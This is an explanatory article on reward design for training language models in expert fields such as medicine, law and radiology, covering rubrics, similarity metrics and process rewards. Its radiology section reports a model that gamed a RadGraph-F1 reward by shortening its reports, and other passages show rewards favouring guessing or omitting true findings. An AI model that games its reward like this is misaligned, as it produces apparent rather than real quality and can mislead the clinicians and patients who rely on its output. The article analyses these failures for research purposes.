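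Letter B gets a positive advantage even though it contains an invented finding, and GRPO applies a letter's advantage to every token in it. This update therefore makes the sentence about the X-ray a little more likely. Over many groups, the penalty should make the invented finding less likely, since a letter like B without the X-ray would score a full 14, but the model has to write some letters like that first. Scoring the steps separately can penalize the error more precisely.

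In the last step, the trainer changes the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a study from the investment company Vanguard, start from a term for each token t in response i:

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)$$

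Here ρ is the probability of a token under the model being updated, divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The objective averages m over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the model wrote "repeat" with probability 0.30 in a letter with a positive advantage, and ε is 0.2, the objective stops rising once that probability reaches 0.36. This *clipping* limits how much the model changes in response to a single letter that scored well by chance. The KL penalty limits the total change over training. Ye and colleagues left the penalty out, while Bansal and colleagues kept it with β = 0.1.

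### Why a pass or fail often teaches nothing

Now suppose the judge passes a letter only if it meets all three positive criteria and contains nothing invented. All four letters fail, so every reward is 0 and so is the standard deviation. The advantages are then undefined, and in practice the trainer sets them to 0. The model therefore learns nothing from the four letters, even though they clearly differ in quality.

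This happens often on hard prompts. If each response passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all G get the same result is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With a group of 8 responses and a 10% success rate, the probability that all of them succeed or all of them fail is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. At a 1% success rate it is 0.92. Doubling the group to 16 lowers the probability at a 10% success rate to 0.19, but requires generating twice as much text. Easy prompts have the same problem, since a 90% success rate also gives 0.43, but the model has less to learn from them.

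A rubric gives partial credit, so scores differ more often, but the differences aren't always useful. Standardising the scores can make a judge's trivial mistake push the model strongly away from a good letter. Suppose seven of eight letters get the same score and the judge wrongly marks one criterion as missed in the eighth. That letter's advantage is −2.65 whether the criterion was worth five points or one, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference.

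A rubric also stops helping once the model satisfies it. A criterion that every letter in the group meets adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the mean removes that amount. Only criteria that the current model meets some of the time still affect training.

### What physicians' criteria look like at scale

In 2025, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of models that has also become a source of training rewards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations in 49 languages. The conversations are realistic but not real consultations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that they came from synthetic generation and from people trying to get models to make mistakes. The doctors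 wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation and 48,562 in all. GPT-4.1 marks models' responses against these rubrics.

Physicians can disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, even though criteria are more specific than an overall preference. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 marks that physicians had given for 34 widely used criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

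Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so strict and lenient doctors are not the main reason for disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing facts to a prompt, but the improvement would probably be small because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

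Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses but disagreed about those in between. Part of this effect comes from how disagreement was measured, because a case that everyone marks the same way can't show any, but a smaller effect remained after they corrected for that. Disagreement may become a problem for GRPO as a model improves, because the eight letters in a group then tend to differ in the details that physicians disagree about.

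### Physicians' answers and models' answers

HealthBench can also score physicians' own writing against criteria that physicians wrote. In the first comparison, which used models from September 2024, physicians writing without help scored lowest, and those who edited a model's answer improved it. The Decoder reports that by April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians.

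OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. Length is probably part of the explanation too. The reference answers that clinicians wrote for *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while models typically produce 200 to 500. Longer answers have an advantage when scored against a list of eleven things to mention or do, and a busy doctor may leave out several items because her patient doesn't need them.

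OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports a comparison that relies less on checklists. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers on accuracy, communication, completeness and other qualities. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes a similar claim about a product for doctors. These results weaken the argument that models beat physicians only because a model grades the answers. But OpenAI was testing its own products on chat answers, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model writes a better discharge letter than the doctor who treated the patient.

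If physicians' unaided answers score below a model's, training the model to imitate those answers could lower its score on the criteria physicians wrote. The physicians who wrote the criteria had more time to think about what a good answer contains than most of them have when answering.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, directly on the HealthBench rubrics. They ran GRPO on 4,000 of the conversations, with four responses per prompt. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, which they kept out of training, the model's score rose from 0.147 to 0.446, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's o3. When the model graded its own responses during training, the score reached 0.500. The responses became more complete and paid more attention to context, but they also became less concise and less readable, and grew until they hit the length limit. The training and test conversations came from the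 same project, so the model may have learned what this group of doctors tends to ask for as well as how to give better medical answers.

*InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical benchmarks, found limited differences between current models on the original HealthBench, so it used OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional instead. The detailed scores show where a model fails, which is an advantage of rubrics over preferences. Among the ten models that ranked highest overall, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients but 48.8 for safety and ethics and 47.0 for medical calculation. All ten did worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. On safety and ethics, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0.

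A rubric also reflects the standards of the place where its writers work. *ClinConsensus* (2026) provides 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 criteria curated by physicians, partly because HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China.

### Law and finance

Outside medicine, the most useful collection is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), for which 182 professionals wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, based on questions that they or their clients would really ask. The legal experts held law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They also wrote 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 per task. Each criterion had to test only one thing and contain everything needed to mark it. The writers first assigned each criterion one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental,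 and then chose a weight from −10 to +10. Under one criterion, for example, a response loses points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but agreement about whether a response met them was lower. Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.589 between two experts and 0.603 between an expert and the model judge that Akyürek and colleagues chose. So professionals can agree that a lawyer should explain the main risk of a strategy but disagree about whether a particular paragraph does so.

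PRBench tests models and does not train them. In late 2025 the best model scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, about half the available points. Models often reached a correct conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning, a flaw that checking only the final answer would have missed.

### Rubrics that a model writes

PRBench needed 182 professionals for 1,100 tasks, and reinforcement learning may need many thousands of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had language models write the rubrics. They gave GPT-4o about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, and for each question it wrote a list of criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria, and the average was 7.5, close to the minimum.

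The researchers compared two ways of turning the list into a reward. In *explicit* aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks, using hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In *implicit* aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the response a single mark from 1 to 10. The judge then decides how to weigh the follow-up advice against the invented X-ray, and nobody can inspect that weighting.

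Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation worked best overall. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they report that their best variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a 1-to-10 score with no rubric. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than lists written for each question.

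In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by physicians with those written by a model. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had physicians' criteria, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
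| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitating the reference answers gave 20.4%. The physician-written rubrics did no better than the model-written ones, even though physicians from the same project wrote the test criteria, which gave the physician-written rubrics an advantage. The 1.1-point gap in favour of the model-written rubrics means little, because another experiment in the same paper, with what appears to be much the same set-up, gave 37.2% where this one gave 35.9%, a difference of 1.3 points.

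Most of the improvement came from having a specific list of criteria. A rubric that a model wrote without seeing an expert's answer raised the score from 23.9% to 32.0%, and including the reference answer added about four more points. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2%, almost as high as with the physicians' rubrics. Ye and colleagues, however, found that synthetic rubrics improved their model less than the physicians' rubrics did, and they attributed this to the quality of the synthetic data.

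### A hundred judgements from an expert

Vanguard's method uses experts directly but sparingly. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite a user's question as a better search query, in four steps:

1. An expert grades about 100 rewritten queries from 0 to 2, depending on whether the passages they bring up answer the question, and explains each grade by scoring four properties of the query.
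2. The researchers turn those explanations into a rubric for a model judge. Keeping the user's meaning has a weight of 0.35, naming the right people, dates and places 0.25, being specific 0.25, and being a clean query 0.15.
3. They check that the judge's scores match the expert's grades before using the rubric in training.
4. They run GRPO on a blend of the rubric score and an automatic score for the passages retrieved.

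The third step is a sensible safeguard that many studies skip, but it is not fully independent, because the worked examples in the judge's instructions came from the same 100 examples. The paper also does not report how closely the judge and the expert agreed.

With a binary reward for finding the answer, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups, compared with about 44% with the full blend. The rubric added little to this increase, since the automatic retrieval score alone reached 41.4%. Easy questions seem to have been the main problem with the binary reward. All eight queries failed in 18% of groups, which suggests that all eight succeeded in roughly three-quarters of them.

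After training on the retrieval score alone, searches found the answer in the top three passages 71.9% of the time, the same as searching with the user's original question. Adding the rubric, which describes a good query, raised that to 74.0%. Two model judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher. Nearly all of the extra signal came from the retrieval score, but the search results improved only when the reward also included the rubric.

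Bansal and colleagues report an improvement of up to 6% over the model trained on the binary reward, but that model did worse than not rewriting the question. The rubric runs also used resampling, a common remedy that replaces uniform groups with new ones, and the binary run did not. The improvement over not rewriting was about 2 percentage points, in a single run.

The paper presents the method as one for financial services, where only an expert can tell a good query from a bad one. But the training and tests used Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions with known answers, and a general-purpose rubric that the researchers would replace for a specialist field. Most careful readers could have graded those 100 queries. It is still unknown whether 100 examples would be enough to capture how a pensions specialist searches.

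### How much of the expert is left

A physician who writes a rubric chooses the criteria and their weights. If a model generates the rubric from a reference answer instead, the model sets both, and the physician contributes only what she put in the answer. In some cases, no physician may be involved. Gunjal and colleagues say that reference answers come from experts or from stronger language models, and they took their 20,000 medical questions from existing collections of reasoning problems.

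One of their published examples shows how a rubric can turn a cautious suggestion into a requirement. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 as a prudent start. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion with the maximum weight of 5. A doctor might well give a different first dose and check the blood again, but she would lose as many points as if she had got the formula wrong.

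Reference answers are also a poor guide to what experts avoid. A good letter doesn't list the mistakes its writer didn't make, so a model has to guess them. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. They suggest that predicting likely mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. The wording of the criteria may also have contributed to this result. They say that pitfalls describe good behaviour, so that meeting one earns points, but the pitfall in the bicarbonate example reads "Does not mention the risks", which a response meets by leaving out the warning.

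Some researchers think it is better not to leave decisions about criteria to individual experts. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the people who wrote HealthBench's criteria gave no reason for weighting one above another, so the weights may reflect different personal standards. *GAPS* instead generates criteria from clinical guidelines, and each can be traced to published evidence. The objection to the weights is fair, but NICE allows for departures from guidelines when there are good reasons, and criteria taken only from guidelines will miss those reasons.

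In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Specialists presumably wrote most of these documents, but they did not choose the criteria. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the rubrics with GRPO, earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics and also improved on four reasoning tests from other sources.

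By June 2026, physicians working with OpenAI had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, a scale few others could afford, and their comments feed into its rubrics. Physicians who read a model's responses can point out mistakes that nobody would have thought to list beforehand, the kind that rubrics written by models tend to miss.

A model could draft the rubric and an expert could correct it, which would take less of the expert's time than writing it from scratch. If the reference letter for the chest-pain patient contains a copied line about normal ears, nose and throat, the model may well make that examination a criterion. A physician reading a list of seven or eight items could delete it in seconds, raise the penalty for invented findings, and add a criterion for a mistake she sees every week.

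## Scoring outputs by their similarity to an expert's text

Writing or correcting rubrics takes experts' time, but many professions already have large archives of finished work. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, holds 227,835 chest X-ray studies, each with a radiologist's report. Developers can use these reports for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or to compute a reward. To compute the reward, the model writes a report on an image and a program scores its similarity to the radiologist's report. Training then makes high-scoring reports more likely.

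Unlike the SFT loss, a similarity reward applies to the model's whole output, so a report worded quite differently from the expert's can receive the maximum score if the metric treats their findings as equivalent.

Simple similarity metrics often fail to score a correct output above a wrong one. Suppose a radiologist wrote "There is a small left pleural effusion", meaning fluid around the lung. One attempt by the model reads "Small pleural effusion on the left", which is correct, and another reads "There is no left pleural effusion", which is wrong. ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap score, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The correct attempt shares three words with the radiologist's sentence, and the wrong one shares five. The score is twice that count divided by the total number of words in both texts, which gives 0.46 for the correct attempt and 0.77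 for the wrong one.

Radiology researchers have developed metrics that depend less on wording. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) used the following metrics, either as rewards or to evaluate the results.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE-L | Words or word sequences that the two reports share |
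| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning between tokens, according to a pretrained language model |
| CheXbert F1 | Agreement on 14 diagnostic labels that a program extracts from each report |
| RadGraph-F1 | Overlap in body parts, observations and the relations between them |
| RadCliQ | A weighted mix of BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph, designed to follow radiologists' judgements; lower is better |
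| GREEN | Matched findings and clinically significant errors, as identified by a language model |

An F1 score balances saying too much against saying too little. If a model's report makes g statements, the reference makes r, and m of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{g + r}$$

### How the choice of metric changed the reports

Gundersen and colleagues started with RadVLM, an eight-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on more than a million chest X-ray examples. They then trained it with GRPO, comparing eight reports per image, and repeated this with four different rewards.

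| Reward | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 53.3 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 59.2 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 61.6 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 59.2 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

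The first three rewards improved every metric. The RadGraph-F1 reward improved only RadGraph-F1 and cut the reports to less than half their length, which Gundersen and colleagues regard as a strong sign of reward hacking. Even RadGraph-F1 rose by only 1.1 points with this reward, compared with 4.9 to 6.8 points with the others. The reward seems to have used a "complete" variant of the score and the evaluation a "partial" one, which may explain some of that gap. RadCliQ also includes RadGraph, but its other components presumably kept the reports from shrinking as much when it was the reward.

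Radiologists describe common findings in much the same phrases, so over thousands of reports, getting the finding right usually means sharing more words with the reference. This helps explain the good result for GLEU, which is surprising given how word overlap scored the effusion example. The improvement on GREEN is also fairly reassuring because none of the rewards included it. GREEN tends to give longer reports higher scores, but the GLEU-trained model gained 4.6 points on it with reports only two characters longer than before.

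The researchers also applied the RadCliQ reward to Qwen3-VL, the general model underneath RadVLM, without any radiology SFT. The resulting model scored better on RadCliQ than the SFT-only RadVLM, at 1.05 against 1.14 (lower is better). But it scored worse, at 22.3 against 30.5, on a version of CheXbert F1 that gives rare conditions as much weight as common ones. A general model probably doesn't name rare conditions often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

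### Preference pairs from rankings and from chance

The same metrics can sort reports into preference pairs for DPO. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, did this with a small model of about 230 million parameters. They had the model write reports, grouped these by disease, and took the highest-scoring ones as the preferred texts. The model wrote nearly the same report for the same image each time, so they picked each rejected text at random from the group's other reports, which described other patients' X-rays. They built 10,000 pairs for each of three metrics (RadCliQ, RadGraph-F1 and GREEN), trained on them, and repeated the procedure twice with reports from the newly trained model.

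The trained model accepts a set of weights as an extra input, so a user can ask for reports that favour one metric. After three rounds, favouring RadGraph-F1 raised that score from 0.227 to 0.273, and favouring GREEN raised GREEN from 0.289 to 0.341. Favouring RadGraph-F1 also improved all the other metrics, unlike in the RadVLM experiment. DPO trained this model on whole reports it had already written, which may have left less room for its reports to get shorter. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not match what clinicians need.

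Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, built their pairs without any metric. They preferred the radiologist's report on the image and rejected a radiologist's report on another image, picked at random. The rejected report's only fault is that it describes a different patient. This training improved RadCliQ for all three model families on two large collections, probably because stock phrases such as "no pneumothorax" appear in both reports of many pairs and so hardly affect the margin between them, which means the model can lower the loss mainly by favouring what is specific to the image. On a third collection with a different reporting style, three of the five trained versions got worse.

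### Separating the findings from the phrasing

Stock phrases are a problem for GRPO too, since it gives every token in a report the same credit. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rewarded agreement with the reference on the CheXbert labels. They also gave extra credit to the words that most affected those labels, such as "effusion". SFT alone gave a label F1 of 0.385. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 0.507, and adding the extra credit raised it to 0.516, so nearly all of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra credit.

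When the labels were the only reward, the outputs were less similar to the radiologists' wording, with a BLEU-4 score of 0.046, about half of what SFT achieved. Adding a word-overlap term to the reward from the start raised the score to 0.081. Training on the labels first and adding the overlap term later raised it to 0.097, with no loss of label accuracy.

Lu and colleagues also report that a fifth of the training images is enough. They favoured images for which ten sampled reports disagreed about the labels, which cut the share of groups with identical rewards from 35.5% to 16.9%. Label F1 was 0.516 with either the full set or the fifth. But the reward was also based on the labels, and the other metrics are evidence against the claim. With a fifth of the images, GREEN fell from 0.311 to 0.258 and RadGraph-F1 fell from 0.289 to 0.231.

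Preference pairs can also mix up style and content. If the preferred report is the radiologist's and the rejected one is the model's, the model can lower the DPO loss by copying the radiologist's style. In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore used a program to match the findings in the two reports. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the model's report to contain the radiologist's findings in the model's phrasing, and used this rewrite as the preferred text. When they used the radiologist's own text instead, word overlap rose slightly and the clinical scores fell. When GPT-4o rewrote the reports without the matching step, the model ended up worse than before DPO.

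They also looked for a second image that the model's mistaken report would have described correctly. They reversed the preference for that image, so the model had to use the image to tell which report was better. The full method raised RadGraph-F1 from 0.346 to 0.372 for the stronger of their two starting models.

### What radiologists have judged

These five studies mainly report automatic scores, computed against the same kind of reports that supplied the training signal. Only Samokhin and colleagues describe a radiologist's assessment. A radiologist with 15 years' experience compared 100 pairs of reports, each pair containing one from the original model and one from the retrained version. They preferred the retrained model in 33 cases and the original in 7, and called the other 60 a tie. A split of 33 to 7 is very unlikely to be chance, but this is one reader's view of one model, and the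 paper does not mention blinding.

One of the paper's examples, meant to show that the retrained model gives more clinical detail, is a reason for some caution. The model's report describes a large right pleural effusion and, in the same sentence, a small to moderate one on the same side. The radiologist's report mentions no effusion, only "massive bilateral lung abnormalities", so someone would have to look at the image to find out whether there was an effusion.

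*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares a model's reports with the reference reports in a blinded test. Six physicians looked at ten X-rays, each with both reports in random order, and their votes split almost evenly, slightly favoring the model. The paper concludes that the reports are of clinically comparable quality, but ten images are too few to support that conclusion. A model that missed a dangerous finding in one X-ray out of thirty would have about a 71% chance of making no such miss in ten.

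### Rewarding whatever makes the expert's answer likely

The model's own probabilities can also provide the comparison with a reference text. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, had models write out their reasoning z before answering a prompt x. The reward was the log-probability that the model then gave to the reference answer y*:

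$$R(z) = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The model gets a high reward if its reasoning makes the reference answer likely, and it doesn't have to write its own answer to be scored.

Some earlier work used the probability instead of its logarithm. This equals the chance that the model would write exactly y*, so it works for short answers but not for long ones. If a report has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.7, the whole report has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.72 brings this to about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, which is still far too small to affect training. The log-probability rises from −71 to −66, which is a large enough change to train on.

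On mathematics problems with short answers, the log-probability reward produced as many correct answers as a right-or-wrong reward, or slightly more. On long answers it only matched SFT, and the models nearly stopped reasoning. One part of the update reinforces reasoning that led to a high reward, and the other directly raises the probability of the reference answer, as SFT does. When there is hardly any reasoning left, only the second part matters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning with a KL penalty or a reward for length, but performance fell. Their long answers were responses to general instructions and mathematical proofs, so results might differ for professional documents. However, reasoning first did not improve RadVLM's reports.

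*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes a variant that scores the model's own answer. The reward is the probability that the model would give the reference answer after giving its own, so an equivalent answer that is worded differently can earn credit.

### A correct finding that the reference leaves out

Suppose an X-ray shows an old, healed rib fracture. The referring doctor asked about pneumonia, and the radiologist left the fracture out. The model's report contains the same four statements as the radiologist's and correctly adds the fracture. Its F1 is 2 × 4/(5 + 4), or 0.89, while the same report without the fracture scores 1. If GRPO compares these two reports, it makes the model less likely to mention the fracture. The matching step that Hu and colleagues use would count the fracture among the "fabricated findings", and the preferred text would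 leave it out.

The formula shows how general this is. Suppose there is a probability p that the reference contains a given statement. Adding that statement to the model's report raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{g+r+1} > \frac{2m}{g+r}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

For a report with an F1 of 0.5, adding a finding raises the expected score only if there is more than a 25% chance that the radiologist mentioned it. If radiologists mention a healed fracture only one time in five, the model scores higher on average by leaving it out, however clearly the image shows it. Reporting a doubtful shadow as pneumonia raises the expected score if there is a 30% chance that the radiologist called it pneumonia. The reward trains the model to predict what a radiologist would write, which differs from what the image shows whenever radiologists leave things out.

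*Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation via Hybrid Natural Language and Clinical* (2026) describes a model with a setting that lets a developer change the balance between saying too much and saying too little when the model writes a report. Setting it to say more should keep a healed fracture in the report, but it will also let in more false findings, because comparing the report with the reference doesn't distinguish the two.

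Scoring is difficult partly because omissions are ambiguous. A radiologist who writes "no pleural effusion" has recorded an absence, but one who doesn't mention effusion may have seen none or may have thought it unimportant. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, measured the effect of omissions in a model's text. They trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model, the checker, saw only the checklist and judged whether a sentence from a report was true. The checklists often left findings out. When a checklist didn't mention a finding, the rate at which checkers accepted a sentence such as "no pleural effusion" ranged from 1% to 97% across eight checkers, even though the sentence agreed with the patient's label.

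This also affected how much the training seemed to help. When Vosoughi and colleagues put the checklists in a fixed order and marked every missing finding as absent, the improvement rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points when measured by the checker that had supplied the reward, but fell from 7.0 to 3.1 points when measured by an independent one. Neither change is statistically clear by itself, but the difference between them is. A program had extracted the labels used as correct answers from radiologists' reports, so even these labels were limited to what the radiologists had written down.

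A metric could count a finding as an error only if the reference contradicts it, and ignore findings that the reference doesn't mention. It wouldn't penalize the healed fracture, but it wouldn't penalize an invented one either. Someone has to look at the X-ray to tell them apart. A radiologist could check just the unmatched findings in a sample of reports, which would take much less time than writing new references.

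## Rewarding the steps of expert work as well as the result

Before writing a radiology report or a letter to a family doctor, an expert chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop looking. An *outcome reward* scores only the result, such as the diagnosis. A *process reward* scores the steps that led to it, such as asking when the pain began or repeating a blood test.

Suppose two agents assess the woman with chest pain. Each is a language model that can question a patient and order tests before it decides. The careful agent asks about the pain and any earlier heart disease, and repeats the troponin test. The guessing agent decides after reading only the opening lines of her record. Both correctly conclude that she isn't having a heart attack, so they receive the same outcome reward. But a later patient whose record opens the same way may be having a heart attack, and only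 the careful agent would find out.

The same problem appeared in PRBench's legal and financial tasks, but the training experiments below all use simulated medical consultations.

### When a guess earns more than careful questioning

Questions and tests take time, so a reward may charge for them. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a model in a simulator where each question costs 0.03:

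$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

Here μ is the patient's true condition, a is the agent's final action, n is the number of questions, and U is the value the researchers gave to each action for each condition. In one of their chest-pain cases, the agent following the best policy asks four questions, finds raised troponin, an abnormal ECG, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure, and starts emergency treatment. The treatment has a value of 0.95 and the questions subtract 0.12, so the reward is 0.83.

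Suppose a right decision about the woman with chest pain is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. The careful agent earns 0.88 if it asks four questions, while the guessing agent earns 1. GRPO compares the two consultations and makes the guess more likely.

Averaging over many patients doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose 10% of the patients who look like her are having a heart attack. An agent that always sends them home is then right 90% of the time. If careful questioning raises this to 98%, the guessing agent's average reward is 0.90 and the careful agent's is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. The guessing agent still earns the higher reward, even though it misdiagnoses five times as many patients and each of its errors is a missed heart attack.

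A penalty for wrong decisions can reverse the order. If a wrong decision scores −L, the averages are

$$\text{guessing: } 0.90 - 0.10L \qquad\qquad \text{careful: } 0.86 - 0.02L$$

and the careful agent comes out ahead once L is above 0.5. So whoever sets the penalty also decides how much questioning is worthwhile.

Even with a suitable penalty, training may not produce the careful policy. Nine in ten patients are not having a heart attack, and for them the shorter of two consultations always ranks higher if both reach the right answer. When the penalty does apply, it covers the whole consultation and does not identify the missing question.

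### Right diagnoses from incomplete consultations

Current models often reach the right diagnosis without doing everything that clinicians expect. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, tested 31 models on 333 consultations written by clinicians from Canada and China. The model questions a patient, whom another language model plays, and uses tools to look up records, order tests or make referrals. It has 32 turns, including its use of tools. To pass a case, it has to meet four requirements:

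- It gives the clinicians' diagnosis or an accepted alternative.
- It uses every required tool (typically five).
- It gets the details of its orders right where the case specifies them.
- It asks about every topic on a must-ask list (typically four).

Claude Opus 5 did best, diagnosing 90.7% of the cases correctly, but it met all four requirements in only 29.4%. Its questions covered 89.9% of the must-ask topics on average, but it used all the required tools in only 44.1% of cases. The gap between correct diagnoses and meeting all four requirements was wider for GPT-5.3-Codex, at 84.4% and 3.6% of cases.

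The test's step limit explains some of the shortfall, but not all of it. On a subset of 50 cases, raising the limit from 32 steps to 45 increased Grok 4.7's pass rate from 22% to 50%, mainly because it then used all the required tools far more often. But its pass rate was only 30% with no limit, and Claude Opus 5 gained just two percentage points when the limit rose to 45.

Gathering information is also a different skill from interpreting it. When Fang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the patient's history and other intake details all at once, it diagnosed 63.9% of cases correctly, compared with 29.4% when it had to conduct the consultation. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation.

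#### Training a small model on these consultations

Fang and colleagues also used their cases to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They collected consultations in which larger models had met all four requirements, and used 1,235 of these for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This was imitation, but the researchers had selected the examples for their steps. They left out consultations that reached the right diagnosis by an early guess unless the model had also done the required work.

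From the resulting model they started two GRPO runs, each with eight consultations per case. One run rewarded only a correct diagnosis. The other used a four-part reward:

$$r = \frac{2D + T + A + Q}{5}$$

D is 1 if the diagnosis is correct, T is 1 if the agent used every required tool, and A is 1 if the details in its orders are correct. Each is otherwise 0. Q is the fraction of must-ask topics that the agent asked about. Suppose an agent guesses the right diagnosis and makes no error in its orders, but covers only one topic out of four and skips a required tool. The diagnosis-only reward gives it 1, the same as a complete consultation with the right diagnosis. The four-part reward gives it 0.65. A complete consultation that ends in the wrong diagnosis gets 0.6, so the lucky guess still scores slightly higher.

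The researchers tested the models on 50 cases held out of training, including 42 with diagnoses that did not appear in the training data.

| Training | Passed everything | Correct diagnosis | All required tools | Must-ask topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 3% | 39.7% |
| SFT | 8% | 39% | 33% | 77.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO on diagnosis only | 10% | 44% | 32% | 76.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO on the four-part reward | 6% | 42% | 32% | 73.1% |

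SFT improved every measure and raised the pass rate by 8 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 15). Neither GRPO run changed the pass rate from SFT's by more than chance could explain. The interval for the difference is −7 to +12 points with the diagnosis-only reward and −11 to +7 with the four-part reward. The pass rates of 10% and 6% correspond to five and three consultations.

These results also cover only the first 30 of 315 planned training steps, before either run had gone through all the training cases once, so it would be premature to conclude that rewarding the steps of a consultation doesn't work. The four-part reward does have a weakness, because its tool component is all or nothing. A model that uses four of five required tools earns no more for that than a model that uses none. If few consultations in a group use all the required tools, the model gets little guidance on how to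 do so.

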